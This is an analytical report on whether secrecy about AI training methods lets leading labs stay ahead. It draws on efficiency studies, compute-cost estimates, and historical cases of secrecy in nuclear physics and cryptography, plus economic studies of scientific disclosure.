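A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient, but this measure leaves out some benefits. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of steps. Multi-query attention mainly reduces the computing resources needed to run a finished model. The larger model's gains for multi-query and sparse attention also look wrong. Both versions ended with a lower loss than the original, which by the study's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

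*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) varied the parts of an even smaller transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, a better optimizer 1.67, rotary embeddings 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference, which Reflection AI would have treated as noise when designing Beam.

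Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reported gains of similar size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes him as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, often equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Most individual secrets are therefore probably worth little, and a follower that misses one of these can make up for it with slightly more compute.

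### Techniques that gain with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. Above the part of the loss that no model can remove, an LSTM's loss fell as C^(−0.067) and a transformer's as C^(−0.093). The gain from switching therefore grows as

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 to 29. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a gain of 352 for an early transformer. Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Later changes to the transformer hardly affected the slope.

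The large estimates are very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the techniques they considered gave a total gain of a factor of 3,360, but changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves that estimate to anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the study extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, and that the slopes might change over that range.

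Both big gains came from techniques that were public by March 2022, so later secrecy could not have hidden them. A leader could still be hiding similar techniques. Those would be the most expensive secrets to rediscover, because a follower might test the right idea on a small model and reject it. DeepSeek nearly made this mistake with reinforcement learning, which failed on its two smaller models.

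Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues, by contrast, that techniques that work better at scale become easier to notice as everyone's compute grows. For example, even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. The article also cites two studies suggesting that mixtures of experts gain with scale. One estimates a 7-fold advantage over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed only a 2-fold advantage. If the higher figures are right, a follower that tested the design with little compute could have badly underestimated its benefit.

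### Data against model design

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the effects of newer training data and newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. A follower at this scale would lose much more by not knowing how to filter its data than by using an old architecture.

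Larger models may benefit less from filtering because they can absorb more mediocre text, and because overly strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to repeat it many times. Better model designs often matter because they stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show. The twelvefold figure is therefore a poor guide to what a leading lab's data methods are worth today, though it supports the view that they are worth more than its architecture.

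### What the experiments behind 36 innovations cost

A technique can be valuable and still be cheap to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The estimates can be converted into money with a formula that Denain and Wu use for training runs:

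cost = FLOP / (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Taking a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an Nvidia H800 chip, 25% utilization and $2 an hour, all within the ranges they use, gives these costs:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $220 |
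| Balancing experts with a bias | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $6,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing some of them still required large clusters, in one case equivalent to nearly 500 H100 chips. The other 27 took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and would cost about $3.3 million at these prices.

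Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and 24 with at most 10²² FLOP each, or about $22,000. A company like MiniMax could have afforded all 36. It spent $141 million on research compute in a year, enough to rent about 8,000 chips continuously, which could have repeated the experiments in nine days. If only a tenth of its experiments had succeeded, MiniMax would have needed three months and $33 million.

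However, repeating an experiment is much easier than thinking of it. The innovations appeared over ten years and came from many groups, with academic researchers producing seven of them. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and much of the later testing at full size. For example, training Chinchilla took more than five times as much compute as the table lists for the scaling laws. Followers therefore benefit from a published paper mainly by learning which experiment to run.

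The catalogue also contains only published techniques, so it can't show how much compute the leaders' secret techniques required, which may be more. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Leaders can also search for techniques much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. Half of those chips could have rerun the 27 experiments in about two hours.

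### How labs divide their research budgets

If finding the right method is the expensive part, labs should spend much more on experiments than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu found that all three companies they could examine did so. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two companies filed before going public.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of those runs |
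|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A follower that knew exactly what OpenAI had learned might therefore repeat its results for a fraction of the original cost. But the other 90% of OpenAI's budget paid for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released, as well as for the search for methods. A follower with perfect instructions would still need some of the data, and would have to check that the methods worked on its own system.

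The budgets also limited how much a follower could gain by shifting money from experiments to training. If they had needed no experiments, MiniMax could have spent 4.4 times as much on its final runs (1/0.226), and Z.ai about eight times as much. Both would also have gained from better methods.

If followers already learn a lot from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. But MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes research on those models.

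Three companies are too few to answer the question, and even a clear pattern would have more than one possible explanation. Z.ai may spend heavily on experiments because secrecy forces it to rediscover what OpenAI already knows, or because any lab has to do this work to build a good model, whatever it has read. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how Z.ai's spending would change if OpenAI published its methods.

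### Can knowledge make up for a tenth of the compute?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't close the gap by using it more efficiently. Efficiency gains that help every lab equally don't narrow the gap, so these labs need an advantage that the leaders can't share. They are unlikely to find new methods faster, since the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying doesn't help enough either, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, and leaders can copy followers in return. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more, but probably not tenfold. It allows for an exception if another breakthrough as large as reasoning models occurs.

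The leading labs still have far more compute than their followers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of MiniMax's annual research compute budget in a day and a third.

The best reply to Epoch AI is that small secrets multiply. Suppose a leader has five techniques that followers lack, each worth 1.5 times the compute. Together they are worth

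1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6,

and a sixth would bring the total to 11.4. Learning them all would help a follower nearly as much as a tenfold increase in chips, even though none of them looks important alone.

But the leader would have the techniques too. If it has ten times the follower's compute and methods 7.6 times as efficient, its total advantage is 76-fold. Publishing the methods would reduce that to tenfold. So Epoch AI can be right that knowledge won't close the gap in compute, even though secrecy makes the leader's total advantage much larger.

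The experiments also suggest that the combined gain from several techniques is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes to the transformer whose separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. They suggest that testing each change separately may exaggerate its benefit, because an old component can do worse in a modern model than in an old one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since another way of analyzing the same experiments gives a combined gain of 2.7.

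The next table applies the shortfall in each study to the five invented techniques. For example, the logarithm of 7.9 is 67% of the logarithm of 21.7, so the five techniques would be worth 7.6^0.67, or about 3.9. The last column converts the result into a delay, as in the previous section, assuming that a follower's compute and efficiency together grow 30-fold a year.

| What the study combined | Product of separate gains | Measured gain | Five techniques of 1.5 each | Delay |
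|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three techniques in the smaller GPT-2 (Sanderson) | 3.65 | 3.48 | 7.1 | 7 months |
| Data and model recipes, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 44 | 15 | 4.3 | 5 months |
| All tested changes since the LSTM (Gundlach) | 21.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5 months |
| Four changes to the transformer (Gundlach) | 3.55 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.6 months |

A strong follower would also find some of the techniques on its own. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If a follower had already found three of the five, the other two would be worth at most 2.25, or about three months.

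Measured lags also make it unlikely that secrets gave the leaders a very large advantage. By the same formula, a 76-fold advantage would put a follower 15 months behind, and a tenfold advantage in compute alone would put it eight months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind in June 2026. If Z.ai had a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, that shortage could explain the whole lag. The leaders could still have had valuable secrets, but only if Z.ai had made up for most of them through distillation, other followers' papers or its own discoveries.

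## Secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

The leading AI labs have not said when they discovered the techniques they keep secret, so outsiders can only estimate how long followers took to rediscover them. Governments have declassified many documents on nuclear physics and cryptography, which lets historians compare the date of a secret discovery with the date outsiders made the same discovery.

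### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938, scientists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, suspected that each split released more neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that physicists in New York might propose to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if they did.

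No cable came for weeks, and in March the French reported that fission releases neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), only one other group was doing a similar experiment. That group, at Columbia University, included Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and it had independently found the same thing by the middle of the month. If either group had kept the result secret, the other would still have found it within days.

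While the number of neutrons released by each fission was still unpublished, Szilard's allies cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, although he doubted that it would work.

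Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would honor a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees. His group also feared losing credit to others, and with it funding for nuclear power research. A misleading American news report had persuaded them that the main result was already public. By the time they published their estimate on April 22, every other important holder of the secret had agreed to the plan. Their refusal ended it, and Columbia gave up its own delay.

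The French paper had immediate effects. In Britain, a physicist decided to warn the government, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote to ministries. Official research followed in both countries.

### The voluntary system of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same. When he asked the government's uranium committee for help, an admiral who was present suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

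Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized the review of uranium papers through the National Research Council, a body that advises the government. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent papers on uranium to Breit's committee, whose members circulated them by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

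The system was not yet working on June 15, when the *Physical Review* printed an important result from two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its connection to fission research. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

The later attempt succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were then defeating France, which changed many physicists' minds about secrecy. It was also easier to enforce, since nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. The earlier attempt had helped too. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that it had made physicists think about weapons and created their first serious system of security review. The government later took over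 this system for the Manhattan Project, its program to build the bomb.

Breit's promise of later publication was at least partly kept. According to APS News (2024), the army said in 1946 that it wanted to relax the wartime restrictions and make useful research generally available where this would not endanger national security.

### The withheld graphite measurement

The best-known case of secrecy in 1940 concerned graphite, a form of carbon that can slow neutrons in a reactor but is suitable only if it absorbs very few of them. In April, Fermi and a colleague at Columbia measured the absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the result. Fermi thought the request was absurd, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group's work, asked him to.

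Nine months later, in January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German scientists then concentrated on heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) rechecked both sides' measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, and they dispute this. Bothe's graphite was the purest that German industry made in large quantities, but it was less pure than any Fermi's team considered, so Bothe was right that it was impractical. The Americans succeeded in 1942 because a Pennsylvania company had an unusually pure raw material and the government gave the work the highest production priority. Park and colleagues also think Fermi's 1940 figure was too low because of experimental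 errors. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave a figure about 60% higher.

Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite would have given German physicists a reason to doubt Bothe's, which was two and a half times as high. But by April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had given them another, by finding impurities in the graphite that explained part of the absorption. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and judged it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. Publishing the American measurement might have saved German scientists a few months of confusion, but it would not have given them purer graphite.

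Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never began a bomb program and that its scientists never worked out how such a weapon would function. Other historians disagree about how hard Germany tried. If Popp and colleagues are right, American secrecy could not have delayed a German bomb by much.

### Flyorov's letter

Outsiders noticed the censorship. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

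In 1940 Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American responded. According to the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, quoted by Ptak, this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Whether the letter changed Soviet policy is less clear. Pais notes in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990) that Golovin thought only that it may have played some role. Moscow also had better information from spies. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Officials ignored it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project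 on September 28, 1942, after intelligence about German work arrived.

Published research had alarmed Soviet scientists earlier. In his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov called for military work on atomic energy, basing his case mostly on foreign papers. So both publication and silence gave rivals a reason to start, but the papers did so sooner and also explained some of the science. Flyorov could learn from the silence only that others thought the subject important.

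### The Smyth Report

Within a week of bombing Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States published a history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2016) calls it "one of the more improbable things to come out of World War II". The government wanted citizens to be able to discuss nuclear policy and the project's scientists to know what they were allowed to discuss. Smyth explained the general science and how the project was organized, but left out most of the engineering. He named graphite, five years after Fermi had agreed to withhold his measurement of it.

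Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman in a memorandum that September, quoted by Grace, that the secret lay mainly in how the bombs were built and in the manufacturing processes. He added that the United States could not hide the science from the Soviet Union without hiding it from most American scientists.

The Soviet project is a good test of Bush's view, because it had both the Smyth Report and much more detailed information from spies. It still took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, although its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had first aimed for 1947. In the two-term lag model, most of this time went to building rather than discovery. In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them finding and mining ore. Kurchatov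 estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year on the first reactor.

The Smyth report may still have helped the Soviet project. Kurchatov could show the stolen documents to very few colleagues, but any Soviet engineer could read the Russian translation of the report, which came out in 1946. Nobody can say how much time the report saved.

### Public-key cryptography

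A few able mathematicians can develop an idea in cryptography without the factories and ore that building a bomb required. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

In the best-known method, RSA, the recipient chooses two secret prime numbers. If they are 5 and 11, the recipient publishes their product, 55, and an exponent such as 3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to a secret power, 27, and divides by 55 again, which leaves the original message, 7, as the remainder. Anyone who can factor 55 can calculate the secret power, but factoring the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long would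 take an ordinary computer far too long.

James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. According to Schneier in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, he started from a classified American idea for protecting telephone calls, in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it. In November 1973, his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that was essentially RSA. In 1974, another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

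American academics knew none of this. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way to agree on a secret key over an open channel in the fall of 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA in April 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until it began releasing papers in December 1997. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

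GCHQ had gained little from its head start. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that the agency was only considering possible applications. Few people there knew of the idea, and outside researchers could not suggest uses or look for weaknesses. The academics' version soon attracted many researchers and businesses.

### The NSA and academic papers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, was unhappy that academics were publishing such work. In July 1977, one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that papers on cryptography could violate arms export laws. Hellman spoke at a conference that October anyway. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he also presented his students' work to protect the students from legal risk.

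In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested and the government soon withdrew the order. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise, and in 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them.

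The arrangement resembled Breit's, but researchers had much less reason to cooperate. The country was not at war, businesses wanted encryption, and papers could circulate outside the journals. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by Merkle on new ciphers after the NSA objected. But outside readers already had copies, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained one and posted it on the internet.

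### Differential cryptanalysis

The NSA had more success with a secret that it shared with only one company. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and consulted the NSA about it. The government published the complete cipher in 1975, but not the reasons for its design. Nobody explained how IBM had chosen the eight tables that scramble the data, and some critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

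In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines both messages, a and b, with the same secret key, k, so the key cancels out of the difference:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. An attacker can therefore follow the difference as far as the tables without knowing the key. A DES table turns six bits into four. For any input difference, there are 64 possible inputs and 16 possible output differences, so each output difference would occur four times if all were equally common. If some occur much more often, the attacker can use them to narrow down the key. In DES, no output difference occurs more than 16 times for any nonzero input difference, and other features of the design keep the most likely differences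 from lining up from one step to the next.

Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full DES cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, so it was hardly practical. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that DES had resisted so well because his team had known about their technique by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, because it would have worked against many other countries' ciphers.

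### Why the rediscovery times differ

| Discovery | Found first | Found again by outsiders | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939, Paris | March 1939, New York | Days |
| Public-key idea | January 1970, GCHQ | Fall 1974 (Merkle); published 1976 | Nearly 5 years; almost 7 to publication |
| RSA | November 1973, GCHQ | April 1977, MIT | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974, GCHQ | 1976, Stanford | About 2 years |
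| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM | 1990, Biham and Shamir | At least 16 years |

The number of people looking probably explains the differences between the discoveries in the table. A shortage of materials can't, because every discovery needed modest equipment or none. After the discovery of fission, physicists at every well-equipped nuclear laboratory had an obvious next question. Only a handful of academics worked on public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but growing computer networks gave them a reason to do so. Once Diffie and Hellman had described what such a system should do, the group at MIT found a practical one in less than a year.

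Outsiders had no such prompt to look for differential cryptanalysis. They did not know that an unpublished method of attack existed, and the silence about DES's tables led many of them to look for a back door instead. IBM had also designed DES to resist the technique, so a researcher who tried an early version of it on DES could easily have decided that it was not worth pursuing. Biham and Shamir also applied it to newer and weaker ciphers, where it was far more effective.

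DES is the closest of these cases to an open-weight AI model. Anyone could examine the full algorithm, but outsiders took 15 years after its publication to discover an important reason for its design. Outsiders may similarly learn little from a model's weights about why its developer chose a particular recipe.

### How AI labs differ

The secrets that lasted longest in nuclear physics and cryptography were about work the public did not know existed. An AI lab cannot easily hide the existence of a technique that makes its product visibly better, because it has to sell the product. After OpenAI announced o1, for example, several labs had similar models within months. A technique that only makes training cheaper is easier to hide, since customers may never see its effect.

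AI labs also have a far larger number of capable rivals than GCHQ had in 1973, and less control over their staff. Official secrecy bound Ellis and his colleagues for decades, while a researcher can leave one AI lab for another and take unpublished knowledge along. AI developers can also learn from a rival's model by paying for its answers and training their own model on them, a method called distillation. Nuclear physics and cryptography had no legal equivalent, and the Soviet Union needed spies to get information from inside the Manhattan Project.

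The material obstacles are different too. A follower with full instructions still needs advanced chips to build a model, just as it would need uranium to build a bomb. But uranium did not become more productive each year, whereas newer chips and better methods keep reducing the cost of matching an older model. The leaders' methods also keep changing. RSA was as useful when the MIT group found it as it had been in 1973, but an AI lab that takes three years to rediscover a training method may find that the leaders have already replaced it.

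## Natural experiments on scientific disclosure

Historians can date rediscoveries in nuclear physics and cryptography, but they can't rerun those cases with the secrets published. Economists can partly get around this problem when an outside event, such as a war or a new law, changes what some researchers can read but leaves others' access mostly unchanged. They can then compare the two groups to estimate how much the information helped.

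### Comparing changes

Suppose a war stops foreign journals from arriving. Scientists then publish less, but they might have done so anyway, because the army has drafted their students. Scientists who mostly read their own country's journals lose students too, so their decline gives an idea of the war's other effects. These invented numbers are papers per 100 scientists a year:

| | Before the war | During the war | Change |
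|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who relied on foreign journals | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Scientists who relied on journals from home | 40 | 34 | −6 |

Losing the journals therefore reduced output by 12 − 6 = 6 papers. With the journals, the scientists who relied on them would have published 24 papers instead of 18, so the loss is 25%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the journals had kept coming. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the groups had changed at similar rates for years beforehand. If the army drafted more students of the scientists who read foreign journals, the method would wrongly attribute part of those scientists' decline to the loss of the journals.

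### International science after 1914

World War I cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. A German chemistry journal that had reached Harvard 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. It compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy side in the First World War with fields that had relied on research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research had been to work from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by 33% relative to the biologists' after 1914. Losing access to the most-cited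 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%.

The main doubt is whether the war hurt these fields in other ways. The result held when Iaria and colleagues compared only scientists in the same field and alliance, allowed for war deaths, or left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries, whose journals still arrived within weeks or a couple of months, also seem to have suffered a decline, about half as large. In the main estimate, the difference between the two declines is not statistically significant. The war and the boycott also kept scientists from meeting at conferences, so the 33% decline reflects more than the loss of journals.

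### American inventions kept secret in World War II

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret for national defense. It issued more than 11,000 such orders and lifted most of them together on November 30, 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference in timing. He measured the gap between secret and public patents of the same type and year, then checked whether it differed for inventions that had been secret longer. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would have been misleading because officials had chosen to keep the more important inventions secret, and these later received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents.

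In the full sample, the length of secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention. Among firms without government contracts for war research, however, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to public patents. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may explain why secrecy did not visibly reduce citations to their patents. The gap was largest in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented one round of follow-on work in the firms' fields, but not stopped such work permanently.

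The effect is less convincing because it appears in only part of the sample. Officials may also have changed their standards during the war, though Gross found little sign of this. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the data miss some of the earliest follow-on work. The secrecy orders hid information, but they also delayed patent rights and kept products off the market, so competitors could neither read about the inventions nor buy them. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont.

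### Publishing patent applications sooner

The US Patent Office used to publish an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required it to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 American patents with applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which had always published after 18 months.

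Relative to their twins, American patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years after publication. Their first few citations also came 25–29% sooner. Part of this speedup is automatic, since other inventors can't cite an application they can't see. Very similar inventions became slightly less common, which suggests that inventors duplicated less of each other's work.

The main doubt about the study is that an American inventor could already read about the same invention in its European twin, so the study measures only the benefit of a second, more convenient publication. It probably understates the value of publishing something that is otherwise secret. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which most Americans couldn't read, the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins measured in the same way. For patents filed through an international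 system that already published applications in one place, the law made very little difference.

This study also gives a rough idea of how much a delay in publication delays use. Hegde and colleagues (2023) say in the published version that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half. American patents had previously taken 30–33 months to receive their first citation, so a cut of 25–29% would be eight or nine months. The raw average, without a comparison group, fell by only three or four months. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the same law reduced licensing delays in the biomedical industry by about ten months. Inventors and companies therefore used the information sooner, but by much less than a year and a half.

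### Patent libraries

Before the internet, inventors who wanted to search complete patents themselves had to visit Washington or one of a few libraries. The Patent Office added dozens of these libraries between 1975 and 1997. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared the areas around 45 of them with the areas around 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents.

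Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 18% relative to comparison areas, or by 8–20% with other comparison groups. The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents tend to explain inventions most clearly. It came mainly from patents that used words new to the area but not to American patents in general, as one would expect if local inventors were learning from distant ones.

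Libraries had to apply to join, and some may have applied because they expected local invention to grow. But patenting in the two groups of areas had followed similar trends for the previous five years, and the order of openings looks haphazard. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco. In an earlier version of the study, Furman and colleagues (2018) reported that the benefit disappeared after the internet arrived.

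### Privately held gene sequences

The company Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001. Companies had to pay for Celera's data on genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced, and negotiate a license for any product based on that data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of these genes by 2003.

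*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) compared about 1,700 Celera genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also checked whether research increased when the restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer attracted less work. These tests also implied that the restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20–30%.

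Anyone could view Celera's data on its website, so the study is about limits on using information, not secrecy. It provides little evidence about how much a hidden method hinders followers, but it does show that a restriction lasting two years or less can have effects many years later.

### What carries over to AI

Several differences suggest that secrecy does less harm in AI than in these studies:

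- **Other sources.** Followers can learn from preprints, new hires and the leaders' outputs. Earlier publication of patents had little effect where inventors already had a convenient source, and patent libraries lost theirs when the internet provided one.
- **Visible products.** The wartime orders could keep an invention off the market, whereas AI labs sell access to models whose methods they hide.
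- **Shorter delays.** German journals reached Harvard more than a year late, and some inventions stayed secret for five years. Followers matched o1-preview in about four months.
- **Computing needs.** A biochemist who reads a new paper can often start using it at once, but an AI developer may first need thousands of chips.

Other differences suggest that secrecy does more harm in AI. Methods go out of date much faster, so each month of delay matters more. The patent studies measure delays in publication, but an AI lab may never publish a method. Labs probably withhold their most useful findings first, and scientists after 1914 suffered most from losing access to the very best research. Expensive computing also makes secrecy more harmful in one respect, because a failed experiment can cost far more than one in biochemistry.

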